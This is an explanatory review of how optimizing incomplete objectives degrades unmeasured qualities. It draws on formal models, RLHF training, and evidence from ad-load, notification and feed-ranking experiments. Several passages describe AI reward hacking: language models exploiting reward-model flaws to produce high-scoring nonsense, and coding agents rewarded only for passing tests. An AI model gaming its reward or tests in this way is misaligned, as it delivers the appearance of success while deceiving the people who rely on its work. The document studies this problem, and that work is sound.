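# Degradation of omitted qualities in trained AI systems and deployed optimizers: the evidence

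## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Many AI systems are built to raise a number, called the objective. Ad software on a search page raises clicks or revenue, a social feed raises the attention that posts receive, and chatbot training raises a score for how much people like the chatbot's answers. The objective rarely covers everything people want from the system. Someone who uses a search engine also wants useful results, and a programmer wants code that a colleague can still maintain next year. Omitted qualities are those that people care about but the objective leaves out.

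A familiar argument in AI safety is that optimizing a partial objective hard enough degrades the qualities it omits. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an essay on the case for catastrophic risk from AI, adds that optimizing for something that merely correlates with the intended behavior can weaken or break the correlation, especially as the optimization grows more powerful. Economists know a related idea as Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

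Russell's "often" leaves open how large the losses are, how soon they start, and how frequently they do not occur.

### The model behind the claim

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, expressed the argument mathematically. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person values more of each. Every attribute has a lowest possible level, and a shared resource limit keeps them from all being high at once. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that objective.

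They prove that if this process settles at some point, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would leave the objective unchanged and free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to increase an included attribute. That would raise the objective, so the process could not have settled.

That result concerns the omitted attributes, and total value could still end up higher. Their other main theorem gives the conditions under which it does not. For every level of value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and at least that good must be closed and bounded (compact). Loosely, going far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limits or bring value below the chosen level. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below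 any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds, roughly, if each attribute yields less and less value per unit of resource as it grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, since wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. When this objective was optimized, total value rose, levelled off and then dropped quickly. Optimizing any other pair of attributes also eventually led to a loss.

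### A worked example

Two attributes are enough to show the pattern by hand. Let total value be ln x + ln y, let x + y be at most 10, and let the objective be x alone. Initially, x and y are both 2.

| x (objective) | y (omitted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At the start, six units of the resource are unused, so the machine can raise x from 2 to 8 without reducing y, and total value doubles. At x = 8 the limit binds, and each further gain in x reduces y. Total value falls below its starting level once y drops under about 0.42. As y approaches zero, ln y and total value fall without limit, while the objective rises only from 9.9 towards 10.

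An evaluator who checked this system at x = 4, x = 6 and x = 8 would find no harm and no warning of it. Because harm can begin after a long harmless stretch, a clean record under weak optimization is little evidence of what will happen under strong optimization. The harmless stretch occurs here because the machine uses up the idle resource before it touches y, but it isn't guaranteed in general. The general theorems allow any path, including one that reduces y from the first step.

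### What the theory leaves open

Neth raises two objections to the compactness condition. The first is that the theorem guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and in practice it may not be able to. Suppose y in the example cannot fall below 1, say because a law or a physical fact prevents it. Optimization then ends at (9, 1), where total value is 2.20, well above the 1.39 at the start. Neth's second objection is that the condition rules out any scale of value that has a floor, and surely optimization can do damage even where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

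Neth therefore proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this condition holds, optimizing the objective eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, it holds if y can fall to 0.1 but not if y stops at 1. Whether it holds for a news feed or a chatbot is an empirical question.

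Both sets of results also concern the long run and do not establish how quickly omitted qualities degrade. Real operators change objectives, cap them or switch systems off long before any limit is reached. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies, which are to hold the omitted attributes constant or to revise the objective at regular intervals while the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Both are hard to carry out when nobody can measure the omitted attribute, which is usually why the objective left it out.

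A complete list of attributes is not a safeguard in itself either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their example is a restaurant agent that values both meals served and customer satisfaction but can still sacrifice satisfaction entirely for volume. They prove that such objectives exist, but say they do not show that training is likely to produce one.

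### How companies test and train these systems

Companies mostly judge product changes with A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions and compare them. One group might see a feed with the old ranking objective while the other sees a new one. Random assignment balances all other influences between the groups (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments*). Any difference between them is then due to the product change or to chance. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes technology companies that run hundreds or even thousands of such tests at once, each with millions of users.

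The method can miss losses in omitted qualities. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues give two weeks as a typical test length, and a slow loss may not show by then. The standard analysis assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users got, which is doubtful on a social network, where people read each other's posts. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues also assume, in their analysis of averages per active day, that the change does not alter how often people visit. They consider this a mild assumption in most tests and advise checking it, but it fails when a change annoys people enough to keep them away.

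Chatbots get much of their manner from preference tuning, which trains a language model to produce answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers start with a model that can follow a user's questions. They collect human judgments between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the assumption behind the scores, which is that the chance a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

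The reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, and an imperfect one. Lambert describes its signal as "at best a proxy objective". Left unchecked, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, training can exploit the reward model's flaws until the language model writes nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity to maximize as

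average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. In practice trainers estimate it token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. If the tuned model gives the token it wrote a probability of 0.9 and the starting model would have given it 0.3, the penalty for that token is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β. A small β lets the model travel far and a large one keeps it close to home. (The best answer distribution under this penalty has an exact formula, which matters for how varied the answers stay.)

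The penalty resembles a cruder version of holding omitted attributes constant. It resists all change, good and bad, and protects a quality only if the starting model had it. Researchers often compare training methods at a fixed KL distance, according to *RLHF Deciphered*, and the distance can also serve as a measure of optimization strength, or how far someone has pushed the objective.

The newest of the common methods rewards only the final result. Lambert calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because it suits tasks where the result can be checked, such as a sum or a program. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define the wider class as objectives whose reward depends on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. One of their examples is a coding agent rewarded for the number of unit tests (small automatic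 checks on pieces of a program) it passes. Outcome-only reinforcement learning gives no credit for honest reasoning or tidy code. Marklund and colleagues argue from a mathematical model that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed outcome-only reward tends towards catastrophe. They also say that most of the reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in an objective) reported in earlier work is benign, and that designers can typically fix it by changing the objective.

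### Degradation and shortfall

People often describe two different findings in the same words. A degradation occurs when optimizing the objective lowers an omitted quality below what it would otherwise have been. A shortfall is a gap between a system and some standard, such as the work of a competent person.

In the example, the gap from the ideal differs from degradation. The best feasible state is (5, 5), with a total value of 3.22. At the starting point, before any optimization, y is already 3 units below its level in that state. At (8, 2) the gap is still 3 and degradation is zero. At (9, 1) the gap is 4, but only one unit of it is degradation. A study that compared the system with the ideal at any of these points would find a large gap, but the gap alone would not show what optimization had done.

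Neth makes a similar distinction for total value. Ideal proxy loss is how far total value falls below that of the best achievable state, and actual proxy loss is how far it falls below that of the starting state. At (9, 1) the ideal loss is 1.02 and the actual loss is −0.81, a gain. So an omitted quality can degrade while people end up better off overall, and a correct complaint about that quality may not be a reason to undo the optimization.

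The starting state is an imperfect baseline because, as Neth notes, value may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimization. A feed may show more angry posts during an election whatever its ranking objective, so the right comparison is the same feed in the same months under a different objective.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence on cause comes from A/B tests that randomly assign the objective, so that the ranking rule is the only difference between versions. Most of these tests compare only two versions. Unless the company tested several strengths of the objective, the results can show that a loss occurred but not how the loss varies with strength.

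Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can supply that shape. Researchers measure the omitted quality in each copy and plot it against optimization strength, which gives a dose-response curve. Checkpoints from a single run are weaker evidence of cause, because they don't show what would have happened under another reward. Researchers can address this by starting several runs from the same model with different rewards. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison for a language model that generates queries. Training on quality alone raised the share of good queries from a baseline of 65.5% to 73.2%, but the median length of the model's written reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. Another run added a length penalty that applied regardless of answer quality. Early in that run, quality reached 72.8% and median reasoning length fell to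 6 tokens. With further training, the share of answers with visible reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, quality dropped to 64.8%, and hard failures rose to 10.5%, against 8.5% at baseline.

Like the worked example, the run has a good stretch followed by a fall. It is a less clear case of omission than it looks, because the penalty was added to the quality reward. The objective therefore included quality but gave it too little weight relative to brevity, which is closer to the restaurant problem of Cross and colleagues than to an omitted attribute.

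Comparing a model's work with human work gives weaker evidence, because it measures how far the model falls short of people. If a model writes clumsier code than a programmer, the cause may be the training reward, the text the model learned from, or a difference in the tasks. Such a study becomes evidence of degradation when it also tests the same model before the optimization in question.

Single incidents come last. An incident can prove that a failure is possible, and sometimes that it is serious. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many similar systems behaved well, and people tend to notice and publish the bad ones. An incident deserves more weight if the operator reversed one specific change and the failure went away, because the reversal works as a rough experiment.

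### What "severe" and "monotone" mean

Statistical significance is a poor guide to severity, because a test with millions of users can detect a trivial difference. A degradation is severe if it leaves the people affected worse off on the whole than they would have been without the optimization, or if it takes the omitted quality close to its floor. By this standard, (9, 1) is a degradation and (9.9, 0.1) is a severe one. The number of people affected also matters, because a slight loss for each of a hundred million users can outweigh a large loss for a few. No experiment can show the degradation "without limit" that the theory describes.

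A dose-response curve is monotone if it never changes direction as optimization strength rises. A curve that stays flat and then falls is still monotone. In the worked example, y is monotone, but total value is not, because it rises and then falls. The same process can therefore look monotone or hump-shaped depending on which quantity a study records. Two measurements cannot show that a curve is monotone. Even a monotone curve need not be a straight line, so a loss of one point in the first thousand training steps does not predict a loss of one point in the next thousand.

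## Search ads and notifications: short-term wins that cost later use

During an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user in that group rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged progress largely by the engine's share of all searches and by its revenue, so the bug looked like an improvement on their main measures.

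People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the query count. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors.

The bug was an accident, not damage caused by optimization, but it shows that worse results could improve Bing's short-term measurements. Kohavi and colleagues draw the same conclusion, noting that Bing would degrade its results on purpose if those measurements matched the company's long-term goals.

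The team's answer was to split the query count into parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Total queries are the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users, so that factor can't distinguish the versions. Queries per session is ambiguous because it rises when people struggle and falls when they give up. The remaining factor is sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues call the key metric to increase, since satisfied people come back more often. For example, someone with 10 sessions a month and 2 queries in each makes 20 queries. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person then drops one session in ten, the total falls to 19.8.

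Bing kept revenue in its test criterion but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. They describe a change that raised revenue dramatically without significantly harming those measures, so a jump in revenue is not in itself a sign of damage to user experience.

The bug test could not show whether users of a worse Bing would leave, but a later experiment at Bing did. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, cites a test in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Greg Linden, who worked at Amazon, recalls a similar episode at the company on his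 blog, glinden (2012). Pop-up ads won their A/B tests, and Amazon kept them for months before its staff could show that they were hurting revenue as well as customers' long-term happiness.

The effects of a bad experience can also outlast its cause. In one Bing experiment that ran for 47 days, sessions per user still differed between the groups for about three weeks after both went back to the same version. In another, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later they had not fully returned to their earlier behavior. Kohavi and colleagues treat these lingering effects mainly as a nuisance, because they contaminate the next test on the same users. A team at Google instead used effects like these as a measurement tool.

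### How Google measured learned ad blindness

Showing more ads on Google's search page brings more clicks that day, but Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) suspected that people also learn from the ads they see. Someone who keeps landing on useless pages may stop looking at ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Good ads may have the opposite effect, ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* describes how they separated this learning from everything else that affects clicks.

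Their method starts with an ordinary A/B test. Google recognizes a returning browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the user's device. The team randomly assigns each cookie to version A or version B, which might be a page with more ads, and keeps it there for about three months so that users have time to form habits.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that tracking the gap in clicks between the groups over those months doesn't reliably reveal the learned change. Version B also affects clicks directly, because its pages are different, and this direct effect shifts with the season and with every update to the ad system. Even a small shift can hide the learned change, which is often much smaller than the direct effect. They found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical models.

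The team changed the experiment so that both groups see identical pages for a while after the treatment ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the group that used to see more ads now clicks 3% less than the other group. Because the pages no longer differ, the gap must come from what the users experienced before. The team also shows both groups identical pages before the test to check that they behave alike to begin with.

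A closing period measures learning only after the treatment has ended. To follow learning while it happens, the team runs a second experiment alongside the first. Every day it draws a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise gets version A, and shows them version B for that day only. The team can then compare this group, which has almost never seen version B, with the group that has had it for weeks. The season and system updates affect both groups alike, so the difference in clicks is again due to learning.

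Cookies are an imperfect stand-in for people, since someone who deletes them looks like a new user and those who keep them for months may not be typical. Hohnhold and colleagues think it unlikely that their results are just an artifact of long-lived cookies, because ad quality predicts the size of the learned effect, and it is hard to see why a cookie artifact would follow ad quality. They also checked that stronger treatments gave stronger effects.

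### The learning curve

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to ad load and ad ranking in this way. In each case, users' willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level and settled there. Exponential curves with one common learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Such a curve has the form

learned change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

where k is the learning rate. The final change differs from case to case, and it is negative for blindness and positive for sightedness.

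The formula shows why a short test misses most of the learning. Participants in the workshop behind Sigerson and colleagues' paper estimated that when social media platforms change how they rank content, some effects on the number of daily users have a half-life of around one month, meaning that half of the final change has happened by then. With a half-life of 30 days, 28% of the final change has happened by day 14 and 88% by day 90. Averaged over a two-week test, the learned part is only about 15% of its final size, while the direct gain from extra ads is complete from the first day.

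*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper by Hohnhold and colleagues, attributes the learning to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked on before, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to. The team also built models that predict the final change from measurements available in a short test. They had few data points to fit, since each one was a separate study of about three months. The effects of changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict than the effects of changes to ad load or ranking.

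In 2011 Google acted on the results by changing its ad auction to also account for the long-term effect of showing an ad. On phones, where the learned effects were strong, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the effects of the cut on users and on the business as positive, but their summary gives no figure for either. This is a company's account of its own decision, and a cut made for everyone over two years is weaker evidence than a randomized test. Still, Google made the cut even though it depends on advertising and so had a strong motive to disbelieve the finding.

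### Nine levels of advertising at Pandora

Google's published account has little detail on how the loss grows with the number of ads, but Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an experiment that measured this. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora gave nine groups, each 1% of its listeners, different combinations of breaks per hour (3, 4 or 6) and ads per break (1, 2, or alternating between 1 and 2). A control group of 10% kept the usual four breaks per hour, averaging 1.5 ads each. People heard fewer ads than planned because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for a slot and the test covered only its mobile apps.

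| Breaks per hour | Ads per break (planned) | Ads heard per hour | Hours listened in final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.74 | 101.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.08 | 101.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.18 | 100.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.62 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.63 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.74 | 99.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.25 | 98.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.29 | 98.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.02 | 97.1 |

Goli and colleagues estimate that each extra ad per hour cuts listening by 2.1%, with a margin of about 0.2 points. Between 2.7 and 5 ads an hour, listening falls as advertising rises, apart from small variations within the margin of error. They tested whether the relationship was curved and found no sign that it was, so going from three ads to four reduces listening by about as much as going from four to five. The range is narrow, though, and these results don't show what would happen at 15 ads an hour.

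In the first months, a 1% rise in ad load cut listening by about 0.02%. The loss grew to 0.07% by the end, levelling off only after 12 to 15 months. An experiment of a month or two would have understated the loss by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a study of a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, likewise found that listening took more than a year to stabilize.

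People mostly responded by coming back less often. About 40% of the lost hours came from listeners who were no longer active in the final month, and another 42% from active listeners who tuned in on fewer days. Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they did tune in. Goli and colleagues suggest that something outside the app, such as the length of a commute, often sets how long a session lasts. This pattern is a problem for short tests, which measure what people do during a visit better than whether they will still be visiting months later.

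Still, the loss is modest. The group with the most ads heard 38% more per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so Pandora still played it about a third more ads in total. Whether that made more money depends on what advertisers pay as the supply of slots grows. The researchers' agreement with Pandora kept them from discussing what the company should do. Heavier advertising also brought in some subscription revenue, because more people paid $4.99 a month for the ad-free version.

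Ads do not always drive people away. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a two-month experiment in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to a less visible part of the page for half of its users. According to Goli and colleagues, people used the engine more when the ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads gave them useful information. A search ad can answer the question someone just typed, which an ad between two songs rarely does. This explanation fits Google's finding that the harm from ads depends on their quality as well as their number.

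Pandora's data also show why experiments are better than comparisons of existing users for measuring the harm from ads. Goli and colleagues repeated the analysis on the control group alone, using natural differences in how many ads people heard. Depending on the method, they estimated that each extra ad reduced listening by 3.5%, 6.3% or 11.5%, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. One cause of these overestimates is that Pandora limits how often one person hears the same ad. Heavy listeners run out of ads, so the raw data would link fewer ads with more listening even if ads changed nobody's behavior.

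### Facebook's notifications

Notifications pose a similar problem. Sending more of them brings more people back to the app today, but people who get a steady stream of dull ones learn to ignore them or switch them off. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook sent people only relevant notifications. Time spent on the app fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

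If Facebook had judged the test on its early weeks, it would have concluded that filtering was a mistake. Sigerson and colleagues report the direction of the two effects but not their sizes, so the case shows only that a reversal can happen.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, Pinterest's badges, which alert users that something new is waiting, raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after launch, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Here a short test overstated the benefit, but the decision to launch was still right.

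A participant in the workshop gave an example of how the measure can go wrong. Suppose that, in past tests, versions that raised use on day 7 usually raised it on day 60 as well. A team that adopts day-7 use as its target could hit it by sending everybody a notification every seven days. Day-7 use would then no longer be a reliable sign of day-60 use, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since reduced notifications on Instagram too. In 2022 it began sending fewer notifications to very active users, who would see most content anyway, and Meta (2022) says that this improved their overall experience. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that penalizes repetitive notifications and reports fewer messages per day with a higher click-through rate. This result is weaker evidence than the Facebook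 test, because dropping the least interesting messages raises the average click rate almost automatically, whether or not people use the app more or like it better.

### Why these firms looked

In all of these cases, the omitted quality eventually affects the firm's revenue, because people who tire of bad search results, useless ads or constant alerts come back less. The objective omitted the quality only because the test was too short to detect this effect. The effect on revenue gave Google a commercial reason to spend years on measurement, and gave Bing and Amazon a reason to change course once they understood what was happening.

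The remedy in these cases was to pursue the same business goal over a longer period, and no firm had to put users ahead of profit. This gives users only limited protection, because even a firm that measures its long-run profit perfectly will count their annoyance only as far as it makes them leave or spend less. At Pandora, it did not make them do much of either. A listener who puts up with two more ads an hour and keeps listening is worse off, but listening hours and revenue do not measure that harm. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, argue that users react less to a heavier ad load than to a price in money, and that this helps explain why most platforms rely on advertising for revenue. Goli and colleagues note that in the later Pandora study, shifting ads between users could raise subscription profits without reducing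 advertising profits overall, possibly leaving listeners worse off.

### How often short and long tests disagree

Reversals, where a change looks good at first and turns out to be harmful or the other way round, seem to be uncommon. Most participants in the 2026 workshop, who came from 15 platforms, did not regard them as a widespread problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues looked through Bing's experiments and found none in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Significantly negative effects more often grew worse with time, as they did at Pandora.

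Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If Netflix's 5 percent rate held elsewhere, which nobody has shown, a two-month test would overturn about 500 of every 10,000 launch decisions. Fewer of these would be true reversals, because some would involve effects that only gained or lost statistical significance.

Two months is also short compared with the cases above. Pandora's losses were still growing after a year, and Facebook's gain appeared only at the end of a year. Firms rarely run tests that long, so there is little public evidence on how effects change over time. The workshop's participants also suspected that published cases overstate reversals, because reversals make better stories.

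The participants expected the exceptions, where early results later reverse, in changes to the quality or relevance of content, in games that press players to spend money, and in some pricing tests. For example, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users who kept the old ranking. Most of the expected reversals involve a firm trading something users value for a quick gain. The 95% figure covers product changes in general, many of which involve no such trade, so it is a poor guide to the risk in a test of heavier advertising.

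When a two-week test and a two-month test give the same result, that result also covers only what the firms measure, which is viewing, retention or revenue. Both tests would miss a loss that never makes anyone cancel or stay away.

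## Engagement ranking on Twitter, X and Bluesky: what users are shown and what they say they want

A social feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so software has to decide which come first. On most large platforms it decides by engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies and reposts that a post is likely to draw. A model trained on past behavior estimates how likely this reader is to do each of these things with this post, and the ranking software combines the estimates into a score:

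score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (repost weight × chance of a repost) + …

In April 2023, Twitter, which became X that July, used ten predictions of user engagement, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). Not all of them were of deliberate acts, since one was of lingering on a tweet for two minutes. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

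Suppose a post's score depends only on the chance of a like, with weight 1, and the chance of a reply, with weight 27, whether the reply is friendly or furious. A reader has a 10% chance of liking a friend's post about a new job and a 0.1% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13. The same reader has a 2% chance of liking an insult to their political party and a 1% chance of replying, so the insult scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29, and is shown first.

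This score does not account for whether the reader wants to see such posts. Some platforms add answers from short surveys ("How interested are you in this post?"), but Milli and colleagues explain that these answers are rare compared with clicks and harder to predict, so engagement still dominates. To find harms that do not appear in usage figures, outside researchers have asked users of Twitter and X directly.

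### The 2023 audit of Twitter

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. Each person installed a browser extension that hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets of their ranked feed. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. This second set was a chronological feed, which depended only on which accounts the person followed and when those accounts posted.

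Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet. They said which emotions they thought the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other political side, and whether it changed how they felt about each side. Both sets came from the same person at the same time, so differences in taste or in the day's news can't explain a gap between them.

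The table gives the main gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how much tweets in the chronological feed typically vary. As a rule of thumb, psychologists often call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
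| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets only | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also carried more sadness and anxiety, by a little over 0.2 each. Readers felt slightly more of every emotion measured, including happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that Twitter tests its algorithms for whether users come back. They were right only about happiness. The results were broadly the same when GPT-4, a language model, labeled the emotions and hostility in place of the readers.

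The last two rows are the most relevant to omitted qualities. Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm slightly more than those in the chronological feed, but they were less satisfied with the political tweets it chose. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site, and a company watching only that number would have had no reason to suspect the drop in satisfaction with political tweets.

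The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, though the main political effects held for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. The bigger limitation is that Milli and colleagues measured reactions to each tweet immediately after people read it, and those reactions, such as a lower opinion of Republicans, may not last.

### Ranking by what users say they want

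Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a different feed. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person had read as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in the feed ranked by what users said they wanted expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than tweets in Twitter's ranked feed. Readers' own emotions shifted the same way. The feed was also less partisan and less hostile. Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

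The echo-chamber effect may be avoidable. When Milli and colleagues tested a variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without readers seeing more tweets from their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil tweets from the other side that people would gladly read. But it would have to predict people's answers, which Milli and colleagues already had.

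### Values on X and the claim of drift

Epstein and colleagues compared X's ranked feed, the For You page, with what people value in life, a broader standard than whether they want a particular post. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users with a standard list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgments labeled the values expressed in posts by the accounts each person followed. The researchers used these labels to estimate which values made a post more likely to reach the person's For You page.

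The researchers compared rankings of values using a correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so users had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation with the values that the For You page promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. These are weak correlations. The For You page tilted a set of posts that mostly suited users against their values, towards tradition, security and obedience to rules and away from caring and dependability.

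Replies may explain the tilt. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to did not, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but they carry the heavy weight described above, so a user who argues with posts they dislike may be training the ranking model to show them more such posts. The data on replies are thin. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labeled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if the 6.8% applies to that set, only about 65 were replies.

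Stanford's press release, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, makes the stronger claim that the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. But Epstein and colleagues only captured people's feeds and recorded what the participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. Data from one day can show a gap between a feed and its reader's values, but not whether the gap is growing. The researchers describe a feedback loop, in which replies shape the feed and the feed prompts more replies, as a possibility that future experiments must test.

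To measure drift, researchers would have to follow new accounts from their first day, or give random groups of users different reply weights and compare their feeds. Only X can easily do the second, and it may have done something close. After the study appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favored replies. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he also said that X had recently multiplied the predicted-reply score by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait (posts that provoke people into responding) by an order of magnitude. If so, changing one term in the score removed most of the ragebait. Bier gave no data, and nobody outside the company has checked the figure.

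### Experiments that changed the feed

Engagement may not be the only thing that shapes X's ranked feed. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data from the Twitter audit and found that the account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner, stood far above the rest. In a politically balanced sample of 376 people, Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility in the ranked feed, but that gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted them. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of predicted engagement from that of any other rule in the code.

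A team led by William Brady at Northwestern University avoided this problem by writing its own ranking rules on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them chronologically. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", pushed down toxic posts and people who post constantly, and raised constructive posts.

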